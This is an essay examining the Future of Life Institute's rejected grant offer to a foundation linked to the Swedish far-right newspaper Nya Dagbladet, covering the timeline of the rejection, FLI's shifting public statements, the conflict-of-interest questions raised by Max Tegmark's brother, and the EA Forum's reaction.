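Even the stricter rules for private foundations would have allowed a grant to an organisation without American charitable status. According to the IRS, a private foundation can obtain written advice from a qualified tax adviser that the foreign recipient is equivalent to a US public charity. Otherwise it must make sure that the recipient uses the grant only for its stated purpose, collect full reports on the spending and pass the details on to the IRS. A foundation that does neither must pay a tax on the grant, and any manager who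 knowingly approved it may have to pay one too.

FLI may have had a policy of funding only nonprofits, which is simpler and safer, and Tegmark may have mistaken the policy for the law. It was also sensible to wait until the foundation was registered before sending it money. But registration in Dalarna would not have given the foundation charitable status in the United States, and FLI would have needed the same controls over its money before and after 20 October.

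If FLI had done only what Tegmark described in the letter and transferred $100,000 as soon as the foundation was registered, it would have had no agreed project and no right to reports, and could hardly have shown that it kept control of the money. A charity that makes many grants would normally deal with this in a contract, so FLI's claim that a grant agreement was still to come is believable. But a contract about reports and permitted spending is not a check on the recipient's politics. Even if step 6 was real, FLI may not have planned, in September, to take another serious look at what Nya Dagbladet published.

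### The evidence for the November rejection

Nobody has produced evidence that FLI paid the foundation anything, and Expo did not allege that it had. When and why FLI decided against the grant is less certain. Expo first contacted FLI on 15 December, so a rejection in November would mean that FLI's own checks stopped the grant, though rather late, while a rejection after 15 December would mean that Expo's inquiry stopped it.

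FLI has consistently said that it rejected the grant before the media asked about it. Shortly before Christmas, its lawyers told Expo that "FLI and its Board" had decided the matter before the magazine made any inquiries. In his first forum statement, Tegmark wrote that FLI's leadership had made the decision "well before any inquiry" by the media, and in an addition dated 16 January he referred to "our November decision". Two days later, FLI said it had also informed the foundation in November. It has not given the exact date, so the rejection came between two and six weeks before Expo's questions.

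All of this comes from FLI or from people it employed. The lawyers' letter adds some support, because a law firm would risk its reputation by putting in writing a date that its client's emails could disprove. But lawyers generally rely on what their clients tell them.

FLI's earliest answers to Expo are harder to fit into its account. FLI says that on the day the magazine first wrote, it replied that it "had decided not to fund the project now or at any later time". Later in the same statement, FLI describes its reply slightly differently, as having been that it had not paid any money and did not plan to. The reply from Tegmark that Expo quoted contains neither. He denied that FLI had approved a grant to anyone in Scandinavia and asked where the magazine had got this "incorrect information". If he had turned the foundation down a few weeks earlier, he could have been expected to mention it.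 But Expo may not have printed everything he wrote, and his mother died that same day, so the omission is weak evidence that there had been no rejection.

The stated reason has a similar problem. The only finding FLI has named from its due diligence is the newspaper's ethnopluralism, which it first mentioned on 18 January. Expo had reported this five days earlier, so FLI's statement does not show that it had found this in November.

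A forum member also saw a tension between this reason and Tegmark's first statement, which cited Swedish press support for the newspaper to cast doubt on Expo's description of it. If FLI had rejected the newspaper two months earlier for its racial doctrine, it was unclear why he would defend it. Tegmark may have seen no contradiction, because he was disputing the word "pro-Nazi" and someone can find ethnopluralism unacceptable without thinking that its supporters are Nazis. But he passed up an obvious opportunity to say that FLI had turned the foundation down because of its politics. Another reader of the statement had to ask whether FLI's reason was the newspaper's far-right views, a conflict of interest or the risk to FLI's reputation.

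Before FLI published its fuller account, one commenter put the chance that Tegmark had withdrawn the grant because Expo found out about it at more than half. That now looks too high. When Expo wrote on 15 December, the foundation had been registered for eight weeks and still had no money from FLI, which had written of paying "promptly". Something had held up the grant before any journalist asked about it, and a rejection in November is the most natural explanation. The delay is the best evidence for FLI's account that does not depend on FLI's word, although it supports only the timing of the rejection, not the reason for it.

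The foundation could have confirmed or denied the date, but Andersson told VICE that he did not want to comment and told Expo to go to hell. His refusal to comment counts slightly in FLI's favour, because he had lost a $100,000 grant and might have enjoyed showing that FLI dropped him only after reporters called. But he was hardly inclined to help Expo, and he may not have wanted to discuss the grant at all.

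FLI's annual report for 2022 also does little to show when FLI turned down the grant. The report does not list the foundation among its grants, but it covers only a selection of them, and a list of grants made would not give the date of a rejection.

Forum members suggested two ways to settle whether FLI had informed the foundation before Expo's inquiry. One member asked FLI to let an independent person check, so that it would not have to publish an applicant's correspondence. The commenter who had run nonprofits wanted FLI to publish the November correspondence. FLI has not published it or announced an independent check. If FLI did write to the foundation in November, both it and Andersson should have a dated copy of the message.

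## How the letter became public, and how FLI explained it

Tegmark's letter became public because Andersson gave it to a Swedish authority, and anyone may read most documents that Swedish authorities receive. FLI's messages to the foundation are still private.

### The file in Dalarna

The Freedom of the Press Act, part of Sweden's constitution, gives people the right to read official documents. Its first version dates from 1766. A document sent to an authority normally becomes a public record on arrival, even if it began as a private letter. The authority must promptly give it to anyone who asks, unless a secrecy law protects the contents. Officials generally may not ask who wants the document or why.

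Andersson sent the letter to the County Administrative Board in September to answer the official's doubts about the foundation's money. From then on, any journalist could request it from the board, as Expo did. Expo evidently saw more of the file, because it also quoted Andersson's explanation to the board and described the board's reply. It did not report when or why it made the request. It had covered Andersson since at least 2021, so it may just have been checking a new foundation with his name on it.

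The file showed that FLI had said it intended to pay, but it probably didn't show whether FLI had since changed its mind. Andersson had no reason to report a rejection to the board, which had already told him that it couldn't take the grant into account. Expo had to ask FLI or the foundation what had happened since September.

### The exchanges in December

Expo emailed Tegmark in mid-December, on the 15th according to FLI, to ask why FLI had decided to finance the newspaper. Tegmark called the information incorrect and, as Expo reported, replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". He asked where the foundation had made this claim, which suggests that he didn't know his letter was in a public file. Expo then showed him the letter with his signature, and he stopped answering its emails.

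Tegmark's denial is true only by the definition FLI gave a month later, under which it has not approved a grant until both sides sign a contract. In September he had used the word differently, telling Andersson that FLI "has approved a grant". His denial may have referred to the situation in December, when FLI says it had already turned the foundation down. But Expo's information was largely correct, and a journalist without a copy of the letter might well have dropped the story after that reply.

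Expo next wrote to FLI's board and its grants team. Anthony Aguirre, a board member, answered on 18 December that FLI "hasn't paid any money" to the foundation "and doesn't plan to". He did not address the letter. He thought Tegmark had probably stopped responding because of personal circumstances, but told Expo to send further questions to Tegmark. Expo got no answer from Tegmark and, a few days later, asked Aguirre whether someone else at FLI could reply.

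Dentons US LLP, a law firm representing FLI, replied to Expo on 23 December. The lawyers repeated that FLI had paid nothing and had no plans to. They added that FLI and its board had decided this before Expo's first inquiry, after detailed due diligence, and that "any implication to the contrary would be false". They asked Expo to contact only them. On 28 December they wrote that they were considering Expo's questions and would respond "in due course". Expo had heard nothing more when it published its article on 13 January.

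None of the earlier replies that Expo reported mentioned a decision to reject the proposal. Tegmark had denied approving a grant, and Aguirre had described only what FLI had paid and planned to pay. But the lawyers' letter shows that FLI was already citing due diligence three weeks before the article appeared, so it did not invent that part of its explanation in response to public criticism.

### What FLI told Expo on the first day

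The Future of Life Institute has given two versions of its reply on 15 December, and neither matches what Expo quoted from Tegmark. In one version, FLI told Expo that it had not paid the foundation and did not plan to, which is almost word for word what Aguirre wrote three days later. Most likely, whoever drafted FLI's statement combined the two replies and dated both 15 December. FLI may instead have sent Expo a second message that day, or Expo may have left out a sentence of Tegmark's reply. FLI could settle this by publishing the email.

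In the other, stronger version, FLI told Expo that it had decided against funding the project "now or at any later time". Even Aguirre did not quite say that in his message, because an organisation can have no plans to fund something it has never considered. The lawyers' letter comes closest to saying it.

Both accounts agree that FLI told Expo well before publication that it would not pay. They can't both be complete about 15 December, and the difference matters in judging how fairly FLI treated Expo afterwards. In its first public statement, FLI complained that Expo had "nonetheless" run its article, implying that the magazine had learned the essential facts on the first day and ignored them. According to Expo, FLI's first answer was a denial that mentioned neither the letter nor the rejection. Expo's article included Aguirre's assurance and the lawyers' claim about the timing, so readers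 could learn that FLI had paid nothing and said it never would.

### Why FLI said so little

FLI later explained that its leaders had been "unusually unavailable". Tegmark's mother died on 15 December, the day Expo first wrote, and he was dealing with the aftermath. FLI's treasurer was on maternity leave, and its secretary was abroad for two weeks. Tegmark also told EA Forum readers that he had just come back from his mother's memorial service, which had delayed FLI's statement.

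This is a good reason for Tegmark's own silence, and perhaps for the abruptness of his first reply, but a weaker one for the institute's silence. Aguirre was able to answer within days, and by Christmas somebody had told the lawyers when the decision was made and what had come before it. FLI could have told Expo in one more sentence that it had written the letter, looked further into the newspaper and turned the foundation down in November. It may have kept quiet on legal advice, but it has not given that as a reason.

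FLI may also have hoped that Expo would not publish. In the EA Forum thread *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* (2023), one commenter argued that FLI should have expected Expo to publish at some point, so lack of time did not excuse its poor first statement. Another replied that many press inquiries never lead to an article, and that an organisation often does better to wait for the journalist to publish. The first commenter has the better case, because Expo had a signed letter from a well-known professor to the editor of a far-right newspaper and was unlikely to ignore it.

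FLI also weakened its defence by saying little. If it had told Expo in December that it had found the newspaper endorsing ethnopluralism, nobody could have wondered later whether FLI had taken that reason from Expo's article.

### The first statement and the Musk headline

Expo published on the morning of 13 January, Swedish time. About 42 hours later, Tegmark posted FLI's first statement as a comment on the EA Forum. A timeline by Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, gives the time as 6:39 pm on 14 January in California, which was already 15 January in Sweden. The comment also shows the date 16 January, which marks a paragraph Tegmark added later.

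In the statement, Tegmark said that FLI had at first been positive about the proposal but had rejected it because of what due diligence uncovered. He did not say what FLI had found, and he did not mention his brother or the letter telling the foundation that it would get $100,000. He also wrote that FLI had given the newspaper and its affiliates "zero support of any kind". That was true of money but hardly of other kinds of support, since the newspaper's side had used his letter to support its application to a public authority.

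Much of the rest was about the magazine Expo, whose headline described FLI as an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit" that had offered to finance a Swedish "pro-nazi group". Tegmark called the headline "clickbait" and objected that Musk was only one of FLI's many prominent supporters and had no role in its grants.

He had a point about Musk. Expo's article does not suggest that Musk knew about the Swedish proposal, and it does not mention Buterin, the more likely source of the money. Musk had bought Twitter a few months earlier and was in the news almost daily, which is probably why his name came first. The headline was accurate, since Musk had funded FLI, but it encouraged readers to connect him with a decision he apparently had nothing to do with.

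Tegmark had a weaker case when he used this to cast doubt on the whole article, because he did not dispute Expo's account of the letter, the registration or his own reply. He went on to write that FLI "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum, and suggested that some of its critics might "have their own agendas", but the issue was whether FLI had known whom it was engaging with.

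### The subsidy and the registration

Tegmark also argued that Sweden's former centre-left government apparently did not share Expo's view that the foundation was "pro-Nazi", since it had "certified the Foundation as charitable" and given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. He added that FLI had granted them no money.

Tegmark cited a payment to the newspaper in the foundation's defence, although he had warned readers earlier in the statement not to confuse the two. His comparison also left out that FLI had intended to give more than three times as much. He mentioned the award but not that the same authority had turned the newspaper down in 2020, which Expo's article describes right before it gives the figure.

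The Dalarna board registered the foundation, and the former government did not certify anything. Registration came two days after Ulf Kristersson's right-wing coalition replaced the Social Democrats on 18 October 2022. Who decided matters more than the timing, because the board had handled most of the application under the old government, and the constitution forbids ministers to tell an authority how to decide an individual case. Registration also does not make a foundation charitable. Swedish foundations can serve private purposes, such as supporting a family, and the Swedish Tax Agency decides separately whether one qualifies for tax relief.

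Tegmark was right that the newspaper received public money while a centre-left government was in office. But a board at the Swedish Press and Broadcasting Authority, not ministers, chose the recipients under an ordinance, a set of general rules issued by the government. The authority's *Föreskrifter om mediestöd* (2021) explains that the government had introduced new kinds of support to strengthen quality news journalism because it thought the older press subsidy no longer addressed the industry's problems.

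The authority did have to consider what applicants published, because only "general news media" could get the money. In April 2021 the government extended editorial support to parts of radio channels, and the amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i mediestödsförordningen (2018:2053)* (2021), required regular, all-round news coverage with a broad range of subjects and perspectives, as well as scrutiny of events fundamental to democracy. Rules like these may exclude a site that publishes only propaganda, but one that ran a Holocaust-revisionist editorial alongside plenty of ordinary news could still pass. Several EA Forum members found ordinary news on Nya Dagbladet's front page.

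An older case shows how strictly Swedish officials once kept politics out of subsidy decisions. The Local's *Editor resigns over 'racist' press subsidy* (2010) reported that the state had awarded 2.3 million kronor to *Nationell Idag*, the newspaper of Andersson's former party, the National Democrats. Ahlquist, a magazine editor and substitute member of the council that distributed the money, resigned in protest. Ahlquist accepted that the decision followed the rules, which barred the council from considering a newspaper's content, but wanted them changed. Tegmark's reasoning would imply that the centre-right government of the time had also vouched for the National Democrats, a party far to its right.

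The official list of recipients also shows that state support does not imply agreement with a newspaper's views, since no government could agree with every publication on it. For 2021, Mediemyndigheten's *Medieekonomi 2022 tabellsammanställning* records about 5.5 million kronor in operating support for *Nya Tider*, a far-right weekly, and about 3.1 million for *Proletären*, a communist one. Operating support is the largest of the regular subsidies. Mediemyndigheten's *Utvärdering av krisstöd till nyhetsmedier* (2021), an evaluation of pandemic aid, classes it as a right for newspapers that meet the conditions.

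Nya Dagbladet got much less, and under a different heading. The list shows 90,239 kronor in editorial support, roughly $10,000 and about a thousandth of what the authority granted in that category. The list does not account for the rest of Expo's figure of about $30,000 "in various grants", which may have been support for innovation and development. The authority paid out 17.8 million kronor in such support in 2021, but the list does not name the recipients.

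The refusal in 2020 is harder to interpret. That year the authority handled 1,413 applications and other support cases, up from 387 the year before, and paid out 500 million kronor in editorial support, compared with 91 million in 2021. If Nya Dagbladet applied for the same kind of support both times, it succeeded only when far less money was available. Expo did not report which support the newspaper had first applied for or why the authority refused. Probably neither decision was a judgement on whether the newspaper was pro-Nazi. If the 2021 award showed that the state did not consider it pro-Nazi, the 2020 refusal would have to count as evidence that the state did.

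Sweden has since replaced the system. According to the culture minister's answer to a member of parliament, Kulturdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2025/26:272 av Markus Wiechel (SD)* (2025), the new support began on 1 January 2024 and is meant to strengthen democracy by giving the public access to independent, high-quality news, mainly local and regional. In a consultation draft, the authority, now called Mediemyndigheten, asked applicants to confirm that they publish at least 45 times a year, have at least 3,000 regular users and address a Swedish audience, and to describe their editorial independence. The new purpose gives officials more reason to consider quality than the rules Ahlquist objected to, but it does not affect an award made in 2021.

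Tegmark, who had left Sweden as a young man, may have misunderstood the press support system rather than misrepresented it. One Swedish forum member guessed that most Swedes know the support doesn't depend on which parties govern, but also assume that a recipient can't be too extreme. Someone who shared that assumption could have made a fair, if modest, defence of FLI's vetting by arguing that if a Swedish authority had missed the newspaper's extremism, an American nonprofit might miss it too. Tegmark instead used the subsidy to dispute that the foundation was pro-Nazi.

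### From complaint to regret

On 16 January Tegmark added a paragraph to the end of his comment, "just to be absolutely unambiguous". He wrote that FLI found Nazi, neo-Nazi and pro-Nazi groups despicable and would never knowingly support them. He dated the rejection to November and expressed regret for the first time, saying that FLI should have understood the foundation and its history sooner and rejected it earlier. He also promised better procedures. But he left in place his complaint about Expo and his argument about the government, so the comment still defended the newspaper's standing.

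On 18 January, FLI published a statement on its website, mostly in the form of questions and answers. FLI acknowledged the letter of intent, set out its seven steps and named ethnopluralism as one reason for the rejection. It also answered the question of nepotism and conceded that its first vetting had been "insufficient". The statement no longer included the complaint about Musk, the argument about the government, the refusal to apologise or the remark about critics' agendas. FLI now wrote that Expo's article and the discussion on social media had raised "many important questions".

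FLI also made smaller corrections to the first version without acknowledging them. It changed "zero support of any kind" to "zero funding", and it now called the foundation "a nonprofit foundation under Swedish law" instead of one that the former government had supposedly certified as charitable. It also told readers that the foundation shared its leadership with the newspaper, whereas Tegmark had only warned them not to confuse the two.

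| Subject | First statement, 14 January | Addition, 16 January | Website, 18 January | VICE's article, 19 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's name in the coverage | Tegmark objects | Nothing new | Dropped | Tegmark objects again |
| The Swedish subsidy | Cited against Expo | Nothing new | Dropped | Absent |
| The letter of intent | Absent | Absent | Acknowledged and explained | Acknowledged |
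| Date of the rejection | Before the media asked | November | November | November |
| FLI's own failure | Absent | Should have understood sooner | Vetting "insufficient" | Initial vetting failed |
| Regret | None | For not rejecting the proposal earlier | For possibly damaging supporters' confidence | None quoted |

FLI said it deeply regretted that it might have "compromised the confidence of our community and constituents", which describes the harm to its reputation more than the mistake that caused it. FLI condemned antisemitism, white supremacy and racism, but did not use the words "apologise" or "Nazi" or mention the size of the grant. It still complained about casual name-calling in public debate, a milder form of its earlier attack on Expo. It acknowledged that others had since found "even more disturbing material" about the newspaper, but did not name them or thank Expo.

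Still, FLI's position changed substantially in four days. In its first statement, FLI treated the story mainly as unfair publicity, but in the second it accepted that people were right to ask why it had considered the proposal at all. FLI has not explained why it changed its mind. Forum members had heavily criticised the first statement, and Tegmark had returned from the memorial service, so criticism and time to think may both have contributed.

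Tegmark's answers to VICE World News, which published its article on 19 January, mostly repeated the website statement, in places word for word. He was slightly more careful on one point, saying that the newspaper's extremism was "not evident (at least not to us)" from its website. But he brought back the objection to Musk's name, in the same words he had used on the forum. Apparently he still believed this complaint, and FLI had removed it from its official statement only because it distracted from the admission of a mistake.

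The same day, FLI added its note that "offering a grant" means sending a contract. FLI was giving ordinary words the narrow meaning they have in its own procedure, as Tegmark had in December when he told Expo that FLI had "not approved" any grant in Scandinavia. Tegmark had not explained the term to Expo, but by January FLI had at least published the seven steps, so readers could see what it meant.

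## The president's brother and the question of conflict of interest

Tegmark's brother wrote for Nya Dagbladet, and many critics saw this as the obvious reason an American institute had picked that newspaper out of all those in Sweden. His work for the newspaper is undisputed, but no one has shown that it led to the offer.

### Per Shapiro and Nya Dagbladet

Per Shapiro is a Swedish journalist who, according to FLI, worked for many years in public radio and television. Expo described him as a recurring writer for Nya Dagbladet over the past few years. He ran a podcast, Folkets Radio ("People's Radio"), which Expo said promoted conspiracy theories. Nya Dagbladet's website carried episodes under the heading "radio reports".

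Tegmark had been a guest on the podcast. VICE World News reported that he had explained why he saw Facebook's planned virtual world, the metaverse, as a threat. An EA Forum member who half-listened to an episode said he spoke for about ten minutes, mostly making his usual case about AI and the concentration of power. Neither account mentions him discussing the newspaper. He had also recommended the podcast on Twitter as one "where the ceiling is high", a Swedish idiom for a place where people can speak freely, and added that it included perspectives "that neither he nor I necessarily share".

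The tweet suggests Tegmark followed his brother's work and knew that some of the podcast was contentious. But he was recommending the podcast, not Nya Dagbladet, and he may not have known where else the episodes appeared.

Expo called Shapiro the only connection it could establish between Tegmark and the newspaper, and left open whether he had anything to do with the grant. Shapiro told Expo he would gladly discuss his journalism. Asked whether he had been involved in contacts between Nya Dagbladet and FLI, he answered, "I have no comment on that." He did not respond to VICE.

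If Shapiro had played no part, he could easily have said so, which makes his refusal a little suspicious. But people have many reasons not to discuss their family with reporters, especially if they write for the newspaper being investigated.

### FLI's answer

Tegmark first addressed the subject on the EA Forum, where a member asked how he could have been unaware of the newspaper's racist content when his brother was a writer there. Tegmark replied that his brother had never worked there but had published some articles in it without being paid.

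Several readers thought this missed the point, because an unpaid contributor can see what kind of newspaper he writes for as well as a paid one can. Another thought the distinction had some value, since Tegmark would probably have heard more about the newspaper if his brother had been on its staff.

FLI gave a fuller answer in its statement of 18 January. The Future of Life Institute posed the question of whether nepotism was involved and, "in particular", whether the president's brother would have profited in any way from the grant. It answered "No" and gave these reasons:

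- Shapiro had written for the newspaper for free, on that understanding "from the very beginning", and never planned to take money from the newspaper or the foundation.
- The grant proposal requested no money for him.
- His podcast was free and non-commercial. The newspaper linked to some episodes, but this earned him nothing because he ran no advertisements.
- The "recent revelations of extremism" had shocked him, and he planned no further association with the newspaper.

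FLI could check the second of these in its own files. It presumably learned the others from Shapiro, and one forum member suggested that FLI should have separated what it knew from what Shapiro had told it. No one has produced evidence that Shapiro was paid or stood to be paid.

His reported shock is harder to assess. A journalist who wrote for the newspaper for years had more opportunity to notice its politics than a grant reviewer did. But a freelance contributor can send in articles without reading much of the rest of the paper, and the worst material was easy to miss.

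### What the answer left out

FLI's reasons all concern money. One critic on the forum called the question about profit a straw man, perhaps an accidental one, because they had not seen anyone argue that Shapiro would gain financially. The critic argued that people who write for far-right outlets usually do it out of conviction, so showing that Shapiro was unpaid did little to settle the matter. Others asked how the proposal had reached FLI and why FLI had thought well of it.

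Read literally, FLI's "No" rules out every kind of nepotism, but the reasons it gave support only the narrower claim. FLI did not say who, if anyone, had introduced the editors to the institute. It also did not say when Tegmark learned that his brother wrote for the newspaper, whether he told his colleagues, or how large a part he played in the August decision. He was on the grants team and signed the letter, so he was involved by September.

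Elsewhere in the statement, FLI wrote that its leadership had acted "independently of any outside influence" in "these final decisions", meaning the decisions not to fund the foundation then or later. FLI gave no such assurance about its earlier decision to support the foundation, which was the decision critics were asking about.

### Financial and personal conflicts

American tax guidance defines a conflict of interest narrowly. The IRS's *Form 1023* guidance, for organisations applying for tax exemption, describes a conflict between a person's duty to further the charity's purposes and "their own financial interests". Its example is an officer who votes on a contract with their own business. The instructions for Form 990, the annual return, also cover "indirect benefits such as to family members", as quoted in *Governance*, a page by the American accounting firm Withum.

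FLI has a good defense under this definition, because Tegmark had no financial conflict if Shapiro would have received nothing from the grant, directly or through the newspaper.

Advisers to charities have long used a broader definition. Nober (2003), in *Conflicts of Interest*, listed family relationships and political activities, along with business interests, as things that can interfere with a board member's duty to a charity. The Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* explains that the IRS's sample policy dates from the late 1990s, when it was a guide for healthcare organisations, and deals mainly with financial conflicts between a charity and its directors and officers. The council suggested that grantmakers might also want to cover personal or political involvements, which can give someone "dual and conflicting loyalties" over a grant.

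Critics complained of a personal conflict of this kind. Shapiro had an interest in the newspaper's survival even if it paid him nothing, because it brought his articles and podcast a larger audience. Tegmark might have wanted to help his brother, or might have trusted the newspaper more because Shapiro wrote for it. That trust could have distorted the decision even if nobody stood to gain anything.

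The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), adopted 13 months after the controversy, distinguishes potential conflicts of interest from actual ones. A potential conflict exists when a "personal, professional or financial interest" might influence someone's judgement, or appears as if it might. An actual conflict exists only when the interest is so substantial that one cannot reasonably expect the person to judge independently. Directors and officers must report potential conflicts, and the rest of the board or committee then decides whether there is an actual one.

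Under these rules, Tegmark would very probably have had to report a potential conflict. Expo and VICE both asked about his brother, which is good evidence that the tie at least gave an appearance of influence. It is less clear that the board would have found an actual conflict. The policy specifically mentions organisations that a relative partly owns or works for. Tegmark said Shapiro was not on the newspaper's staff, and nobody has suggested that he owned any of it. The policy also generally excludes cases where the benefit to the decision-maker is "tenuous or remote".

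A policy from 2024 can't show that Tegmark broke a rule in 2022, and FLI's tax filings don't establish what he had to disclose at the time. ProPublica notes that FLI reported "conflict of interest transactions" in its 2022 return, but its summary does not describe them. They almost certainly did not involve the Swedish foundation, because FLI never paid it.

The 2024 return gives more detail about FLI's procedures. According to the text on Siviq, a website that presents data from nonprofits' tax filings, all board members and officers filed annual disclosures, the entire board reviewed them, and FLI identified no conflicts that year. A procedure like this might still have missed Shapiro's articles, because an officer filling in a yearly form may not think of a brother's unpaid journalism. The articles would have become relevant only when the newspaper's editors applied for money.

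### A favour, misplaced trust or coincidence

Some critics concluded that Tegmark was doing his brother a favour. One forum member thought family was probably his only reason for backing the grant. The suspicion has some basis. Tegmark was one of only three people on the grants team, and a small Swedish newspaper was an unusual choice for an institute that had mostly funded scientists, universities and educational videos.

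Another forum member guessed that Shapiro had wanted the foundation registered and had got its founders to ask FLI for the letter. Nothing supports this guess, and the county official's doubts gave Andersson enough reason to want a letter.

The rejection is some evidence that the grant offer was not a favour. If the president had been determined to help his brother's newspaper, he had time to send a contract after the foundation was registered and before Expo's first email. But colleagues may have stopped him, or he may have changed his mind. No published document shows Shapiro asking FLI for anything.

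Misplaced trust would explain more of what happened. If Tegmark knew the newspaper as a place where his brother published, he may have assumed that it was unconventional but respectable and seen less need to check. One forum member doubted that Shapiro would have described it to his brother as extreme, because Shapiro probably didn't see it that way himself. A friendly contributor might have described it much as FLI first saw it, as a "right-of-center" newspaper. Misplaced trust would also explain FLI's surprise in the autumn, which is harder to explain if Tegmark had known the newspaper well and backed it anyway.

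But FLI attributes that impression to its own research, not to Shapiro. The same forum member pointed out that Tegmark may not have remembered that his brother wrote for Nya Dagbladet, since Shapiro had worked for several better-known outlets. Misplaced trust fits the known facts well, but mainly because it requires only that one brother had a good opinion of the newspaper, which would not appear in any records.

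Coincidence is also possible. FLI received "scores" of applications from around the world in 2022, and Swedish editors looking for American money could easily have thought of Tegmark, who was famous in Sweden. FLI liked the newspaper's opposition to nuclear weapons in Sweden, a reason unrelated to Shapiro.

The critic who had complained of a straw man found this hard to believe. If many far-right newspapers had applied to FLI, the critic argued, one might have been approved by mistake, but it was much less likely to be one that published the president's brother. This is a reasonable argument against pure coincidence but a weaker one for favouritism, because the family tie may have affected who applied rather than whom FLI chose. Nya Dagbladet published Shapiro's articles and carried his podcast, so its editors could easily have learned about his brother's institute. They could have applied,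 and FLI could have misjudged the proposal, without any involvement from him.

The email or form used to submit the proposal would probably show whether Shapiro had introduced the editors, and the grants team's notes might show whether anyone mentioned him. FLI has published neither. Until it does, it is unclear whether the offer resulted from misplaced trust or an ordinary vetting failure, and there is only weak evidence of a deliberate favour.

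### Two of the five board seats

The controversy also drew attention to another family tie. A forum member argued that a husband and wife should not hold two of the five board seats at any organisation that asks the public for donations, even if it discloses this on its tax return. The member thought it was worse that they appeared to be president and treasurer.

FLI's return for 2022, as summarised by ProPublica, bears this out:

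| Board member | Position in 2022 | Pay from FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | President | $466,421 |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Treasurer | $91,827 |
| Anthony Aguirre | Secretary and executive director | $391,144 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Director | None |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Director | None |

According to a related charity's filing, also on Siviq, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married. They had been FLI's president and treasurer since its first return, for 2014, and neither took pay until 2022. The arrangement therefore had nothing to do with the Swedish proposal.

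American charities may have relatives on their boards but must disclose the relationship. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Disclosure of Key Relationships* explains that the IRS asks about family ties to spot possible insider transactions. In its 2024 return, FLI counted only two of its five voting board members as independent. "Independent" has a technical definition on the form, as the IRS (2013) pointed out in its answers to common questions, so a board member who doesn't meet it may still exercise sound judgement.

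The couple could not outvote the other three members, and FLI has not said that the board voted on the proposal in August. Its lawyers mentioned the board only in connection with the rejection. There is no evidence that Chita-Tegmark had any part in the grant.

Their marriage would have mattered more if the board had needed to decide whether Tegmark had a conflict of interest over his brother. His wife could hardly have judged that neutrally, so the decision would have been left to the other three members, who would first have had to be told about the potential conflict. Under FLI's 2024 policy, if a person does not disclose a potential conflict, another director who knows about it should raise it. Tegmark's wife was the director most likely to know what his brother did for a living.

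## How the effective altruism community reacted

The letter and the family tie would have caused an argument on the EA Forum at any time, but Expo's article appeared when the movement was already under strain. FTX had collapsed two months earlier, and members were still asking why so few people had voiced their doubts about Bankman-Fried. In the week of the article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2023) had also apologised for a racist email he sent 26 years earlier, and members were arguing about both the email and the apology.

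The day before Expo's article, Shakeel Hashim, then head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, published the centre's condemnation of Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). The next day, a forum member objected that the centre was pretending to speak for a community it did not accurately represent.

Some readers confused the Bostrom and Tegmark affairs, because Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Tegmark ran the Future of Life Institute (FLI). One critic of FLI added a note explaining that the "two dramas today are not related".

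### The first 42 hours

Bensinger later put together a timeline in *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, the forum thread about FLI's fuller statement. The timeline uses California time.

| Time | Since Expo's article | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January, 12:46 am | | Expo publishes its article |
| 4:20 am | 3½ hours | The first forum post about it |
| 6:46 am | 6 hours | Hashim calls for a full explanation |
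| 9:18 pm | 20½ hours | Hashim finds it "very weird" that FLI hasn't condemned the newspaper |
| 14 January, 3:43 am | 27 hours | A commenter tells FLI to address the matter as soon as possible |
| 8:16 am | 31½ hours | Another commenter suspects a "sinister" explanation |
| 6:39 pm | 42 hours | Tegmark posts FLI's first statement |

Hashim wrote that he was giving his personal opinion and not the centre's. He called the story "absolutely horrifying" if true. If FLI had knowingly agreed to fund a neo-Nazi group, he didn't think the people responsible "ought to have any place in this community". He wrote that he didn't understand why FLI hadn't explained itself yet. By 15 January, his comment had a score of 110 for value and 109 for agreement, which forum members vote on separately.

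One member agreed with Hashim but was surprised to hear this from him, because Hashim had written a post on why effective altruist organisations were saying so little in public, and his employer was keeping quiet about FTX. Hashim answered that FTX involved a bankruptcy and apparent crimes, whereas here it seemed "something deeply immoral was done, but nothing more than that". He was still describing how things looked "on face value", but much less conditionally than in his comment that morning.

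Some commenters in *[Linkpost] FLI alleged to have offered funding to far right foundation*, the thread that Nordmark had started, were harsher. One, titotal, wrote that if the letter was genuine, someone at FLI was "either grossly incompetent or malicious". Another, Jason, thought FLI would very likely have spoken up if it had an innocent or merely negligent explanation. He argued that unless a satisfactory one was coming, "the stonewalling strongly points to a more sinister one". A third wrote of "the squalid character of Tegmark's choices" and thought Tegmark had probably "distributed" $100,000 for his family's sake, although Expo had not reported that FLI paid anything.

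Titotal's comment has held up best, because it allowed for incompetence and FLI soon admitted that its vetting had been insufficient. Jason's inference was weak even when he made it. FLI's explanation turned out to be negligence, and it had kept most of that explanation to itself for a month, a combination he had thought unlikely. Another member, Jeff Kaufman, warned him that organisations can take "weirdly long" to make even obvious statements, perhaps because someone is travelling or nobody knows who has to approve the text. Jason agreed in general but doubted that this applied to FLI, since it had got a lawyer's letter to Expo within days.

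Tegmark then confirmed Kaufman's guess by mentioning the memorial service. Hashim immediately apologised to him for "jumping to conclusions".

One of Tegmark's supporters was also hasty, writing under his statement that they respected him for not giving in to "the inquisition", however questionable his actions. The supporter admitted to knowing little about the facts and later withdrew the comment as "really poorly and hastily worded".

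### The reader who guessed most of it

Early in the discussion, one commenter bet at better than even odds that the story contained a "major misrepresentation". The commenter thought that either the letter was a forgery or FLI had approved the grant pending due diligence and then pulled it. The latter would be "mildly embarrassing" and probably mean that a grant evaluator hadn't done their job. A Swedish member who knew Expo's work put the chance of forgery below 5%.

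When another member later checked the votes, the prediction had a score of 25 for value but minus 31 for agreement. After FLI published its fuller statement, someone called the comment "entirely correct", and others told those who had voted against it to think about why they had been so sure.

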